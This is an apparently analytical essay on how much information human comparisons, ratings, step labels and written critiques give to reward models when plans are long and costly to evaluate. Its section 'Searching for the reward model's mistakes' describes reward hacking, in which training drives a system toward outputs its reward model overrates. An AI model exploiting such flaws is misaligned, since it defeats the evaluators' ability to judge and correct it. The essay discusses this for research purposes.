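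*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Benjamin Van Roy's group at Google DeepMind, used a rule that makes this distinction. Its reward model had 100 slightly different output layers, which acted as 100 plausible reward models. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 responses, and the system sent the evaluator the pair on which the 100 predictions varied most. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

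This method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match standard training with 200,000. At ten hours per output, that would cut reading time from 2,000 person-years to 200. It also cuts the number of label bits from twice the top of jsteinhardt's range to well within it. The extra responses take computation but no human time, because people read only two of the 16.

Active selection produced only part of the tenfold gain. The standard method collected every comparison on outputs from the original language model, while the new one updated both the language model and the reward model after each batch of 64 comparisons. When the new method kept these updates but picked pairs at random, it still did much better than the standard method, though not as well as with active selection. Asghari and colleagues predict a thousandfold gain at a million comparisons, but this relies on extrapolating the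 standard method's curve from 200,000 comparisons to a billion.

The evaluator in these experiments was another reward model, based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It both answered the comparisons and judged the final results. Asghari and colleagues chose a much larger model than the one they were training so that its preferences would be harder to learn, but its answers still followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which people's answers do not.

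Active selection is limited to the outputs available, so no number of comparisons can reveal that people want something they never see. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their values varied much more than the responses of 21 language models. When a model wrote four responses separately, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking for four responses with diverse values in a single request raised this to 60%. The researchers then trained models to favour a particular set of values, with an AI judge choosing between responses. The trained models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time when the judge chose from varied responses by a single model, but little more than half the time when the responses were written separately, even if they came from all 21 models.

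Picking responses that look different is not enough, though. Shen and colleagues found that training on pairs of dissimilar responses, rather than the same number of random pairs, often helped their smallest model, with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to those with a billion or more. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), about the site later renamed Arena, describes a simpler form of selection for a simpler task, ranking about 50 models from 240,000 votes. The site showed users more contests between models with similar records, because their order was still in doubt.

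### Comparing outputs that share a beginning

Developers can also change how the outputs in a dataset relate to one another. Normally the system writes each response from scratch. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had it write a tree of responses instead. The system writes one complete response, goes back to a point partway through, and writes a different ending. Repeating this gives a set of responses, many of which share an opening. Evaluators then compare pairs drawn from the tree.

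Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage by picturing all possible responses as points in a network. Each comparison links two points, and pretraining has already linked responses with similar meanings. The reward model compares two new responses through a chain of links between them, and each link adds uncertainty. The arrangement of a fixed number of comparisons therefore affects how well the model generalises. In their analysis, trees reduce uncertainty faster when tasks are diverse and comparisons are scarce. Under other assumptions, independent responses do better or uncertainty falls equally fast with both.

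They tested the idea on three tasks, with about 20,000 comparisons for each method. They trained one language model with each reward model and compared the results:

| Task | Tree-trained model's win rate against the one trained on independent responses |
|---|---|
| Conversation | 74% |
| School mathematics | 63% |
| Summarising dialogues | 58% |
| Average | 65% |

The tree method won 70% of the time against the language model as it was before this training, and the standard method won 62%, where 50% would mean no difference. The tree-based reward model was also better at choosing among many responses. When it picked the best of 4, 8 and so on up to 512 responses for further training, the results kept improving as the number of responses grew, while they improved little with the standard one.

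GPT-4 made the comparisons and judged the winners in place of human evaluators, so the 65% partly measures how well each method reproduced GPT-4's preferences. Qiu and colleagues report that they reached the same conclusion when they checked against known correct answers.

Trees also reduce reading, because an evaluator can skip the shared opening. This leaves 21% less text to read on average, although it saved nothing on the dialogue summaries. The saving could be greater for long plans. Suppose each plan takes ten hours to read and has three equal parts, with two versions of the first part, two continuations of each, and two endings for each of those. The 14 parts make eight complete plans and take 47 hours to read instead of 80. Using a tree this way assumes that the evaluator can remember how each plan began, and that good plans can share a beginning. A tree with only two openings may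 miss the best plan if that plan needs a different first step.

### AI judges

The cheapest option is to ask another AI model which output people would prefer. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists a dataset with about a million AI-generated preferences, compared with 20,000 human comparisons in OpenAI's WebGPT dataset. According to Lambert, many teams new to this kind of training skip human data altogether because it is expensive and difficult to collect.

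AI judges often agree with people. *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data, reports a test on 300 pairs of responses. Annotators could choose either response or a tie. Two people agreed nearly 80% of the time, a person and an AI judge agreed between about 80% and 90% of the time, and two AI judges agreed more than 90% of the time. Agreement was lower in an earlier test, from 2023, in which GPT-4 matched Meta's annotators on only 58% to 59% of comparisons, while reward models trained on Meta's data matched them on 63% to 65%.

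An AI judge can label a million pairs as easily as a thousand, but this does not produce a thousand times as much information about people. Let V be what the evaluators want, K everything the judge has to go on (its training, its instructions and any human labels), and L the labels it produces. For a given set of outputs, L depends on V only through K. Information theory then gives

$$I(V; K, L) = I(V; K)$$

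where I is mutual information, the measure behind useful bits. Someone who already had everything in K would learn nothing more about the evaluators from L. Suppose nothing in K shows whether patients would accept a treatment that kills one person in a hundred. If the judge guesses that they would, it may approve thousands of plans on that basis, but all those labels repeat one guess.

The labels can still be very useful, because the system in training doesn't have K. A large judge may have learned from its training data what makes an explanation clear, and its labels can pass this on to a smaller model. Asghari and colleagues' experiments used this setup, with a Gemini-based evaluator and a much smaller language model. A judge can also do work an evaluator would otherwise have to do, such as checking that a plan's budget adds up. In theory this adds no information, because the answer was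 already implicit in the plan, but it saves the evaluator time. If the judge runs the plan's code or looks up a published result, it does obtain new information about whether the plan would work. People still have to specify what they want from the plan.

Using several AI judges adds less than it seems to if they make the same mistakes. If two judges each matched people's choices 80% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree with each other on 68% of two-way choices. At 90% each, they would agree on 82%. The judges in *TaP* agreed on more than 90%, so their disagreements with people were not independent. The judges may share a bias, or they may have been right where people made occasional mistakes. Comparing the judges with the majority verdict of many people would help distinguish these explanations, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Community Alignment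 has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, so it could be used to run this test on everyday requests.

Human labels remain valuable even when a judge is good. If the judge predicts a person's two-way choice correctly 80% of the time, asking the person as well yields up to 0.72 bits, or up to 0.47 if the judge is correct 90% of the time. Some of that is the person's error, but the rest is information about the evaluator that the judge's prediction doesn't contain. A developer could therefore use the judge where it is reliable and human evaluators elsewhere.

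To do this, the developer has to know when the judge is reliable, and its agreement with people on short responses is weak evidence that it is reliable on long plans. A judge may pick the clearer of two summaries but fail to pick which of two drug trials would succeed. Repeating the 300-pair test with plans that take ten hours each to evaluate would take each annotator 6,000 hours, or three working years. If the judge agreed with people on 80% of the pairs, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

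## What more comparisons cannot supply

A larger budget buys more comparisons, and active selection makes each one more informative, but neither can supply information that comparisons don't contain. An evaluator who prefers plan A to plan B gives the same answer whether A is slightly better or would save a million more lives. Adding evaluators also doesn't help if they all miss the same flaw.

### The same rankings can favour different strategies

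Suppose a system can answer requests with one of three strategies. It can't tell three kinds of request apart, so it has to use the same strategy for all of them. Its results might be worth this much to the evaluators:

| Strategy | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Or they might be worth this much:

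| Strategy | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

C is the best strategy in the first table and the worst in the second, but the rankings are the same in both: A, C, B on the first two requests and B, C, A on the third. However many rankings the learner collects, it can't find out which table is true. Picking A may get it only 74% of the best possible total, and picking C may get it only 15%. Choosing at random, with A about three-quarters of the time, guarantees an average of 80%, and no other choice guarantees more.

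*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) uses an example of this kind to show how standard training can go wrong. With error-free comparisons, this training amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, with requests as the voters. On each request, a strategy gets one point for every strategy ranked below it. A gets four points in total, C three and B two, so A wins whichever table is true. C is a compromise candidate because it ranks first on no request but may be acceptable on all of them.

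Their main result covers any training algorithm that learns only from comparisons. They assume that pretraining has fixed the system's m capabilities, and that later training only teaches it which capability to use for which request. Requests far outnumber both the capabilities and the distinctions the system can draw between requests. Comparisons are free of error and unlimited in number, and the learner can ask for them at any point in training. Even so, for every pretrained model and every algorithm, there are scores for which

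$$\frac{\text{best achievable average score}}{\text{average score after training}} \ge c\sqrt{m}$$

where c is a constant that the theorem leaves open. A system with 10,000 capabilities could therefore fall short by ten times as much as one with 100.

This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show that real evaluators' preferences look like it. The worst case also depends on the system being unable to tell requests apart. A system that recognised the third request could use B there and A elsewhere, and rankings alone would lead it to the best total in both tables. Rankings are therefore enough to choose among plans for one disease, but not enough when a system has to choose a general way of working that helps in some cases and hurts in others. Evaluators could solve this by comparing strategies instead of single outputs, reading all three results from A and all three from C before choosing.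 At ten hours per output, that would take 60 hours per comparison instead of 20.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking, in which a model stops to check and correct its reasoning, is a compromise strategy like C. Most of the backtracking they examined in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 served no purpose, but a model that can't predict when backtracking will help has to do it often. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they picked two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human evaluator, chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. This fits the theory, but the test leaves out cases where backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one.

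### Learning the gaps from mistakes

An evaluator who sometimes errs can reveal more about the gaps between scores than one who never does, because errors are more common when the scores are close. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone comparing A with C on the first request prefers A about 52% of the time if C's score is 0.9 and 71% of the time if it is 0.1. Answers from about 70 evaluators with independent errors would distinguish the two cases, with a 5% risk of error in each case. If each output took ten hours to read, the evaluators would need 1,400 hours in total to measure that one gap.

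Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on this. Close calls may not produce more mistakes than easy ones, and a developer would have to know in advance how the error rate depends on the gap. Some plausible error rates also reveal too little. Suppose an evaluator prefers A to C with probability

$$\frac{u_A}{u_A + u_C}$$

where the u's are the two scores. Only the ratio matters, so scores of 0.02 and 0.01 produce the same answers as scores of 1 and 0.5. The learner can't tell which requests have the most at stake, and Zhao and colleagues prove that its shortfall can then grow in proportion to m instead of √m.

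Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, asked what a reward model learns when evaluators don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The data show how often evaluators prefer one output to another. A reward model can match those frequencies exactly only if each output has some positive number h for which, in every pair,

$$\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \frac{h(A)}{h(B)}$$

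Suppose evaluators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. The odds are 2 for each pair, so they multiply to 8 around the circle. The ratios of the h's always multiply to 1, so no scores can match these odds. Training settles on the closest fit, which gives all three outputs the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Those predictions stay about 17 percentage points off, however many comparisons are collected.

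Pukdee and colleagues tested this in a simulation, raising the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. When the answers followed the formula, the average error in the predicted percentages fell from 6.9 points to 2.8. When the answers did not follow it, the error fell only from 10.2 points to 6.6, although the learned scores were just as close to the best available fit. They warn that the formula may also fit data poorly if the preferred output is an edited version of the rejected one.

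Even when the formula holds, the scores have no natural zero, so a ranking alone can show which plan is best but not whether that plan is good enough to carry out.

### When ratings and rankings conflict

Scoring each output could recover the gaps, but scores often disagree with comparisons of the same outputs. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate a small language model's responses from 1 to 7. They collected comparisons of the same responses separately and checked whether people preferred the higher-rated one. The ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59% of 500 pairs. When GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks on 42,000 pairs, they disagreed on 58%.

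| | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 41% | 42% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45% | 49% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

Most of the conflicts involve a tie, so complete reversals are much rarer than conflicts overall. Still, when both formats produced a winner in the human data, the winners differed about a third of the time.

Much of this disagreement may have little to do with the format. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one person's choices matched the majority of three others, counting half a match when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the ratings and rankings in the table agree 63.1% of the time. Switching from rankings to ratings may therefore change the verdict no more often than switching to a different evaluator.

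The format did affect how people judged the results of training. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People then judged the picks against another model's responses. When they compared the responses directly, picks based on rankings improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and picks based on ratings by 5.3. When they rated the responses instead, the improvements were 4.3 points for rankings and 5.0 for ratings. Rankings no longer had a clear lead, and the remaining difference is small enough to be chance.

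Ratings can also distort the gaps they are supposed to measure. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an evaluator whose average rating is the square of the true score. The order of the outputs stays the same, but a true score of 0.7 becomes 0.49. If strategy C had a true score of 0.7 on all three requests, it would beat A by 2.1 to 2, but A would lead by 2 to 1.47 in the ratings.

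Ji and colleagues prove that learning from comparisons has an advantage over learning from ratings when ratings are extremely biased, but no provable advantage when comparisons are equally biased and uncertain. They conclude that comparisons probably work well in practice because people make them with less bias and uncertainty. This is an empirical claim about people, and it could be false for plans that take ten hours to read.

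### Graded answers and finer scales

Evaluators can also say how much better one output is than another. A single graded comparison of A with C on the first request would be enough to tell the two tables above apart, because the evaluator would call A slightly better if C scored 0.9 and much better if C scored 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues regard a small amount of scored feedback as perhaps the most promising remedy. They cite a proof that it can keep the shortfall within a constant factor if the number of scored judgments grows with the square of the logarithm of m. Evaluators could flag especially poor outputs or state how strong a preference is. Either would take hardly any extra time for an evaluator who has already spent ten hours on a plan.

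Developers don't always use the detail they collect. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, report that Meta's annotators marked four levels of preference for its Llama 3 models, but that training treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest. They propose turning each answer into a number z, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie. Training then minimises

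$$-z\log p - (1-z)\log(1-p)$$

where p is the reward model's predicted probability that the first output wins. If three-quarters of people would prefer that output, a plain choice still has to be recorded as 1 or 0, which is right only on average over many evaluators. A graded answer can be right by itself. Liu and colleagues prove that if graded answers are also right on average, they make a reward model less likely to learn chance patterns from a limited dataset. In their experiments, finer levels improved accuracy, and so did including some ties.

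But their suggested instructions define "slightly better" as better in the opinion of 75% of the population. That measures how many people share a preference, not how strong it is. If everyone agrees that A is slightly better than C, the correct label under this definition is "better", just as it would be if A were vastly superior. To recover the size of the gaps, evaluators would have to judge how much the difference between outputs matters.

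Finer scales can also help a developer learn what a whole population thinks from a small sample. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, each on an 11-point scale. They used answers from up to 20 people to predict the distribution of the other 19 people's answers. A trained predictor matched simple averaging with about 54% fewer people. The saving fell to 44% when the researchers reduced the answers to five points, and to almost nothing at two points.

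The reason is that averaging discards detail. To estimate how many people would score something at least 4, it uses only the number in the sample who did so, whereas the predictor also uses how far above or below 4 each person's score was. Kluver and colleagues found no gain from rating scales beyond six points, but they measured something different, how consistently one person repeats a rating. The Thai results may not carry over to long plans, because each question took moments to answer and the predictor needed earlier questions that a larger group had already answered.

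### What rankings of three reveal

Pairwise comparisons also don't show which outputs appeal to the same people. Suppose people split 50–50 on every pair of three plans, A, B and C. If opinions of the three plans are unrelated, each plan is the favourite of a third of the population. If A and B are so alike that people who like one also like the other, C is the favourite of half the population, and A and B of a quarter each. More pairwise comparisons can't distinguish these two populations, because every pair splits 50–50 in both. Asking people to pick the best of the three distinguishes them quickly.

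*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, MIT, 2025) proves a general version of this. It assumes that scores vary across the population according to a joint normal distribution, a set of bell curves that can be correlated. Under that assumption, pairwise comparisons never determine the correlations, but choices among three options determine both the correlations and the average scores, apart from the overall scale and a constant. The number of three-way rankings needed to estimate both to within ε for n items grows roughly in proportion to n²/ε², and no method can do much better. The bound for the paper's method also contains a factor of more than 10^18 even in the best case, so it establishes how fast the number grows but can't be used to plan a budget.

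They tested the idea by predicting a person's choice between two items from the same person's ranking of four others. In a simulation with equally popular items and strong correlations, a model trained on pairs was right 50% of the time, and one trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. The gains on real data were much smaller. For one set of sushi preferences, accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for a standard model that ignores correlations. The two models did about equally well on jokes and films. Some items in those datasets are popular with nearly everyone, which makes many choices predictable without correlations.

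Correlations matter more when someone has to choose a set of options. For the best two-item sushi menu, the standard model selected tuna and fatty tuna, which appeal to the same people. The model trained on three-way choices replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion, and the new menu included more people's favourites. A developer who wants several plans to suit people with different values has a similar problem. Training commonly splits each ranking into separate pairs, which discards the information needed to solve this problem.

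### Error or disagreement

When evaluators split 60–40 between two plans, 40% of them may be wrong, or people may want different things. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that the right interpretation depends on the evaluators' role. They may be applying the designers' standards to new cases, supplying evidence, or deciding for the public as a representative sample of it.

A majority vote makes sense when the question has a correct answer, such as which of two drugs works. Suppose each evaluator is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority vote of 101 evaluators will then be right about 98% of the time, although reading two plans each would take them 2,020 hours in total, or about one working year. When the question is how much risk a patient should accept, a 60–40 split among evaluators may be what the developer needs to know, and recording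 only the majority's answer would lose it.

Coyne therefore considers agreement between evaluators a sensible check on their work when they apply the designers' standards or judge facts, but not when they represent a population. The paper recommends separating the dimensions of a judgment and handling each in its own way. For a cancer plan, that could mean asking oncologists whether the treatment would work and a representative group whether its risks are acceptable. The group can't be wrong about its own preferences in the way the oncologists can be wrong about the drug, but it can still base its decision on their errors.

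### Blind spots that evaluators share

Suppose evaluators wrongly approve a fraction f of bad plans. Then one check can improve the odds of a good plan by at most a factor of 1/f:

$$\frac{\text{good plans approved}}{\text{bad plans approved}} \le \frac{\text{good plans}}{\text{bad plans}} \times \frac{1}{f}$$

The two sides are equal if the evaluators approve every good plan. With a base rate of one in ten billion and f of one in a million, there are then 10,000 bad plans for each good one, as calculated earlier. In the LessWrong exchange, jsteinhardt expected double-checking to reduce such errors, while JBlack objected that repeated checks are not independent.

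How far a second check helps depends on its overlap with the first, which is the share of the first check's false approvals that it also approves:

| Overlap | Bad plans approved for each good one |
|---|---|
| 100% (same blind spots) | 10,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.0001% (independent) | 0.01 |

The table partly supports both arguments. A second check that catches 99% of the first one's mistakes is valuable, and three such checks in a row would bring the ratio down to 0.01 if each caught 99% of what the previous ones missed. But a single extra check would have to catch 99.99% of the first one's mistakes just to make a good plan as likely as a bad one. Another user in the thread replied to JBlack that the trend matters less than the constants, because checks only have to be good enough for the task. With a base rate of one in a million instead of one in ten billion,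 the first check alone would produce even odds.

Adding evaluators removes only the errors they don't share. If each has an independent 10% chance of approving a given bad plan, a majority of eleven will approve it about 0.03% of the time. But if one bad plan in a million has a flaw that nobody with their training would notice, even eleven thousand evaluators will approve that plan. Evaluators who can't see the flaw will also rank the plan as if the flaw weren't there. A laboratory test of the drug would probably catch more of what a careful reader misses than a second reader would.

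Developers also can't confirm that false approvals are as rare as one in a million. To be 95% confident, they would need evaluators to reject about three million bad plans in a row. Reading them would take 15,000 working years, and the developers would need another way to know that all the plans were bad.

### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

The calculation for approvals assumes that plans arrive at random, but training searches for the outputs the reward model scores highest, including ones it overrates. Searching too far leads to overoptimization, which Pukdee and colleagues call reward hacking and describe as a continuing challenge.

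A simple model shows why accuracy on ordinary outputs gives little protection. Suppose a reward model ranks outputs perfectly except for one in a million, which is worthless but gets a higher score than any normal output. The system draws outputs at random and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Selection bits | Outputs searched | Chance of keeping a worthless output | Average share of all outputs that the kept one beats |
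|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0002% | 67% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 6% | 94% |
| 20 | 1 million | 65% | 35% |
| 23 | 8.4 million | 99.98% | 0.02% |

This reward model would predict 99.9998% of comparisons between random outputs correctly, far better than any real one. Using it to apply ten bits of selection would improve quality enormously, but increasing the selection to 23 bits would destroy that quality. Developers can limit the damage by stopping early or by penalising the system for drifting from the pretrained model, but finding a plan as rare as one in ten billion random plans takes 33 bits, ten more than the level that destroys quality.

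More comparisons of random outputs would rarely expose the flaw. A set of 900 comparisons has about a 0.2% chance of including a worthless output, and a set as large as Llama 2's would include about three. Comparisons of the system's latest outputs work much better, because a system that has learned to exploit the flaw produces worthless outputs constantly. Evaluators who recognise these outputs as worthless can correct the reward model in the next round. But if the evaluators also mistake them for good outputs, they will prefer them, and the next round will train the reward model to keep scoring them highly.

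## Feedback that says where and why an output fails

An evaluator who spends ten hours on each of two plans and reports only which is better leaves out most of what they learned, such as where the worse plan would fail and why. Writing that down might take another hour.

### How much an evaluator could report

People produce information slowly, but much faster than one bit every twenty hours. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the rate at about 10 bits per second for a wide range of activities. Their main example is a skilled typist, who types 120 words per minute, or two per second. With five characters to a word and one bit to a character, this gives

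$$2 \times 5 \times 1 = 10 \text{ bits per second}$$

Ten hours contain 36,000 seconds, so someone who typed at this rate the whole time would produce 360,000 bits, or 72,000 words.

The estimate that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per character goes back to Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Shannon based it on experiments in which a reader guessed a passage one letter at a time. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry 4.8 bits. But English is so predictable that in one passage the reader guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly on the first try. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) finds that the rate is lower for children's stories than for fiction or poetry.

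*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that researchers dispute the rate of 10 bits per second, and cites an estimate of 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimated only 13 for conversational English, using a language model to measure how predictable each word was. Part of the gap probably comes from the method, because a better predictor assigns fewer bits to the same words. Any of these rates would allow at least 360,000 bits in ten hours.

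A review doesn't need to be 72,000 words long. A 500-word review would contain about 2,500 bits, but only some of them would be useful. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on brain–computer interfaces, explains that Zheng and Meister count only differences that change the result of a task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder doesn't. If the task is to improve a plan, the choice between "supplier" and "vendor" adds to the 2,500 bits without changing the result. Summaries of the plan don't help much, because the learner already has the plan.

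The learner may also predict some of the criticism. Shannon imagined an identical twin of the reader, who would make the same guesses and so could reconstruct the passage from a record of where the reader guessed wrong and the correct letters there. Similarly, a learner that can predict most of what an evaluator will write gains information only from the rest. If the unpredictable part were 2% of the review, it would still supply 50 useful bits for about eleven hours of work, while pairwise comparisons of new plans would take at least 1,000 hours to supply as many. The 2% is only an illustration, since the true share depends on the learner and the evaluator.

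The evaluator could also answer questions instead of writing a review. Someone who has just read a plan could answer 34 yes-or-no questions about it in a few minutes, and 34 is the minimum needed to identify one plan among ten billion. But the learner would have to generate the right questions. If the plan's fatal flaw is that a supplier won't cooperate and no question covers the supplier, the answers won't reveal the flaw, whereas an evaluator writing a review could choose to mention it.

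### Marking the steps that fail

The simplest way for evaluators to give more information is to mark which steps are wrong. This is called process supervision, while feedback on only the final result is called outcome supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) treats pairwise comparisons of whole attempts as an extension of outcome supervision, because they don't show which step made one attempt better than the other.

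An evaluator who marks the first wrong step in a ten-step plan has eleven possible answers, including "none", so the answer has 3.5 label bits. For a 100-step plan, it has 6.7. These are modest gains over the one bit in "right" or "wrong", but the learner also no longer has to work out which step caused the failure.

Suppose a plan has twenty steps and fails if any of them is wrong. The learner wants to know whether to use method A or method B in step 7. A always ruins the plan and B is sound, but each of the other nineteen steps has a 10% chance of being wrong, so plans with B succeed only 13.5% of the time. If the evaluator says only whether each plan would succeed, the learner needs 21 plans with B for a 95% chance of seeing even one success, and reading them would take 210 hours. An evaluator who marks every faulty step can rule out A after reading one plan that uses it. Comparing two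 plans that differ only in step 7 could also settle the question, if the evaluator can tell which of two failing plans is closer to working.

The best-known test with human evaluators is in OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to mathematics problems, one step per line, and evaluators labelled each step positive, negative or neutral. The researchers used labels only up to the first incorrect step. They argue that this takes about as much work as giving an overall verdict, because without a known answer to check against, judging a solution means looking for its first mistake. The dataset has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, about eleven per solution.

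The researchers trained a process reward model to predict the probability that each step was correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T$$

A solution with ten steps that each look 95% certain scores 60%, and one doubtful step can pull the score close to zero. GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, so choosing the best one for each problem supplies 10.9 selection bits. The highest-scoring solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems. The process reward model did better than a reward model trained on final results, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. A search for rare plans needs a reward model that stays reliable under stronger selection.

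The process reward model also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. Using it to pick the best of 100 solutions gave 72.9% correct answers, compared with 63.8% for the reward model trained on final results and 61.3% for a majority vote.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of marking steps. The outcome reward model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, drawn at random and graded by their final answers. The human evaluators mostly saw convincing wrong solutions, because the researchers expected to learn more from those. For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues replaced the human evaluators with their large process reward model, which labelled identical sets of solutions either step by step or as a whole. Smaller reward models trained on the step labels did better with every amount of data tested. Using the same AI labels, the researchers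 estimated that choosing convincing wrong solutions made training about 2.6 times as data-efficient. The human data therefore show that step labels can train a strong reward model, but the controlled evidence that they work better than overall verdicts comes from AI feedback.

Lightman and colleagues also report that in 2022 Uesato and colleagues found similar final performance from both kinds of supervision on school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a stronger model and much more human feedback, any of which could explain why their results differed.

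Even with step labels, a dataset of this size is impractical for long outputs. At ten hours per solution, reading 75,000 solutions would take 375 working years. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls step labels the gold standard for finding which step caused a failure, but notes that having an expert judge every step is expensive. It describes a compromise in which the evaluator labels only every kth step. If an output has a hundred steps and k is ten, the evaluator gives ten labels instead of a hundred but can miss an error in the other ninety steps. This saves little time if the evaluator has to read the whole output to understand any one step.

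Marking also requires the steps to be written out. In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the user so8res argued that a complete plan for something like biological research is too large to write in advance, because each experiment depends on the results of earlier ones. A practical plan leaves later choices to whoever or whatever carries it out, so an evaluator who marks "run the first trial" as sound still can't mark the decisions left open.

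### Marking faulty passages

For ordinary prose, evaluators can mark passages instead of steps. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers checked answers to factual questions and highlighted passages that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and facts that were wrong or unverifiable. They also noted whether each answer left out important information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. During training, the system received a relevance reward after each part of a sentence, a factual reward after each sentence, and a completeness reward at the end. The total reward was a weighted sum of the three, so developers could change the weights to favour, say, completeness over brevity.

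The same workers also compared answers in pairs. Systems trained on the marked errors did better than those trained on the comparisons for all three kinds of error, in both human and automatic evaluations. This is direct evidence that detailed human feedback helps, but the tests measured only the kinds of error that the workers had marked, so other flaws could have gone unnoticed.

Workers often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well about which sentences contained a factual error. They agreed more on each kind of error than on which answer was better overall. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the more concrete definitions of the error types. Two people who find the same faults may still rank two answers in opposite orders because they weigh a factual error against a missing detail differently.

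Both tasks took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65. Marking covered one answer while the comparisons covered four, so marking took about four times as long per answer. The reference answers for these questions average only 65 words, so reading an answer takes seconds and marking errors takes much of the time. With plans that take ten hours to read, marking would be a much smaller share of the work.

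Wu and colleagues ran another experiment with an automatic classifier in place of human feedback. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to avoid toxic language. One version received a single reward for the whole output, based on the classifier's toxicity score. The other received a reward after every sentence, equal to the amount by which that sentence lowered the score. If $T_j$ is the toxicity of the text up to sentence j, those rewards add up to

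$$(T_0 - T_1) + (T_1 - T_2) + \dots + (T_{n-1} - T_n) = T_0 - T_n$$

The intermediate scores cancel, so the total depends only on the toxicity of the finished output, as in the first version. The two versions therefore rank complete outputs for the same request in the same order, but only the second shows which sentence raised or lowered the total. Locating the fault made a large difference. The average toxicity of the worst of four outputs was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward per output, and 0.081 after training with one reward per sentence.

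More detail doesn't always help. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models using about 5,000 AI-generated images, each with overall ratings from nine people. One model was trained directly on those ratings. Others first predicted up to twelve separate qualities, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the objects in the prompt, and then combined them into an overall score. The direct model predicted people's ratings better. But AI models had supplied the scores for the separate qualities, so the result doesn't show that detailed human feedback would fail in the same way.

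One likely explanation is that the twelve qualities missed some of what people cared about. If an evaluator likes an image for a reason that isn't on the list, a model given only the listed qualities can't learn that reason. Detailed feedback did help in a second experiment with artificial preferences, where the researchers knew which qualities mattered. A form with fixed boxes therefore also needs an overall judgment, and preferably space for problems its designers didn't expect.

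### Explaining why a plan fails

Habryka hoped for "mechanistic and detailed feedback" without specifying a form. This could mean criticism of how a plan is supposed to work, such as "this step fails because the supplier has no reason to agree". Marking the step as wrong shows the learner what to change, and the reason also counts against every other plan that relies on someone who would gain nothing by cooperating.

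Feedback that identifies a flaw could narrow a search quickly. Suppose that one plan in ten billion is good, and an evaluator names a flaw that 90% of the remaining plans share. Ruling out plans with that flaw cuts the number of candidates by a factor of ten, which supplies 3.3 selection bits. Ten such criticisms would cut ten billion plans to one. If each came from reading a new plan, the reading would take 100 hours. The ten-digit code was quick to find for a similar reason, since marking a digit wrong ruled out a billion codes. For plans, the calculation assumes that the evaluator is always right, that each new flaw is shared by 90% of the plans that remain, and that the learner can recognise the flaw wherever it occurs.

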